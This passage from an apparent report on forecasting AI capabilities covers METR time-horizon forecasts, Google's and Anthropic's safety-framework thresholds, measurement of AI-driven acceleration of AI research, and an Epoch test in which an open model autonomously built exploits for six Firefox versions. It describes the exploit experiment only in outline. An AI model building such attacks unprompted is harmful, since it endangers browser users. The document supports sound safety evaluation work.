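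Cotra's forecasts used the time horizon instead. In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. By November the best models had reached about 40 hours, or one working week. Cotra's median was too low by a factor of 1.7, which is less than three months of progress at the current pace.

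The measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 in February led Cotra to expect much longer time horizons, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a revised guess of over 100 hours by the end of 2026. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, going from 40 to 100 hours would take nearly five months, so in November the January forecast looked closer than the revised one. The comparison isn't exact, because METR changed its tasks in between and the 100 hours referred to software tasks like those in the old suite. Still, extending a smooth trend did fairly well here, and reacting to a single noisy measurement probably made the forecast worse.

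### Early warnings in safety frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks define levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Google calls these Critical Capability Levels and sets them for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and deceptive behaviour by models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on those models, says Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of them. But the model was significantly better than its predecessors at tasks that could help with cyberattacks, so Google began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards for the first cyber level. The extra tests found no model at that level either.

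Here a rising score prompted action before a model reached the threshold, as an early warning should, but Google couldn't tell from it when a model would reach the threshold. The report's results on machine-learning research also show why an average is not enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the human baseline on average, but on two tasks its best attempt beat the best solution by a human expert, and users can also make several attempts.

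Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for the speed of AI progress. It applies when the company observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to AI research, and when AI's contribution is a plausible cause. Measuring that speed requires a continuous metric, and Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to *Epoch AI*, a summary of Epoch AI's work, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

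Using internal data, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little beyond the index.

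The curve has so few points that more than one pattern fits it. In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the curve and found that it also fits a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Part of the apparent doubling would then be a one-off gain. METR's analysis rules out a jump alone, but not a jump combined with a steeper slope.

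The threshold was a late warning at best. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra notes that earlier the same week, the company had said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Continuous measurement made the acceleration visible, but by then, if METR's estimate is right, it had been under way for about a year.

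Nobody in these cases used a finer metric to forecast when a model would gain a particular dangerous ability. Researchers sometimes find such an ability only after a model is public. In November 2026, Epoch's researchers had GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled setting. Bogaart and colleagues describe how it built working attacks on all six, for about $1,000 each and without human help, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The researchers couldn't get the same result with Chrome, but thought that better prompting or a stronger model might succeed. Scoring the Chrome attempts by milestones could indicate how close the next model is to succeeding, though the estimate would probably be too low.
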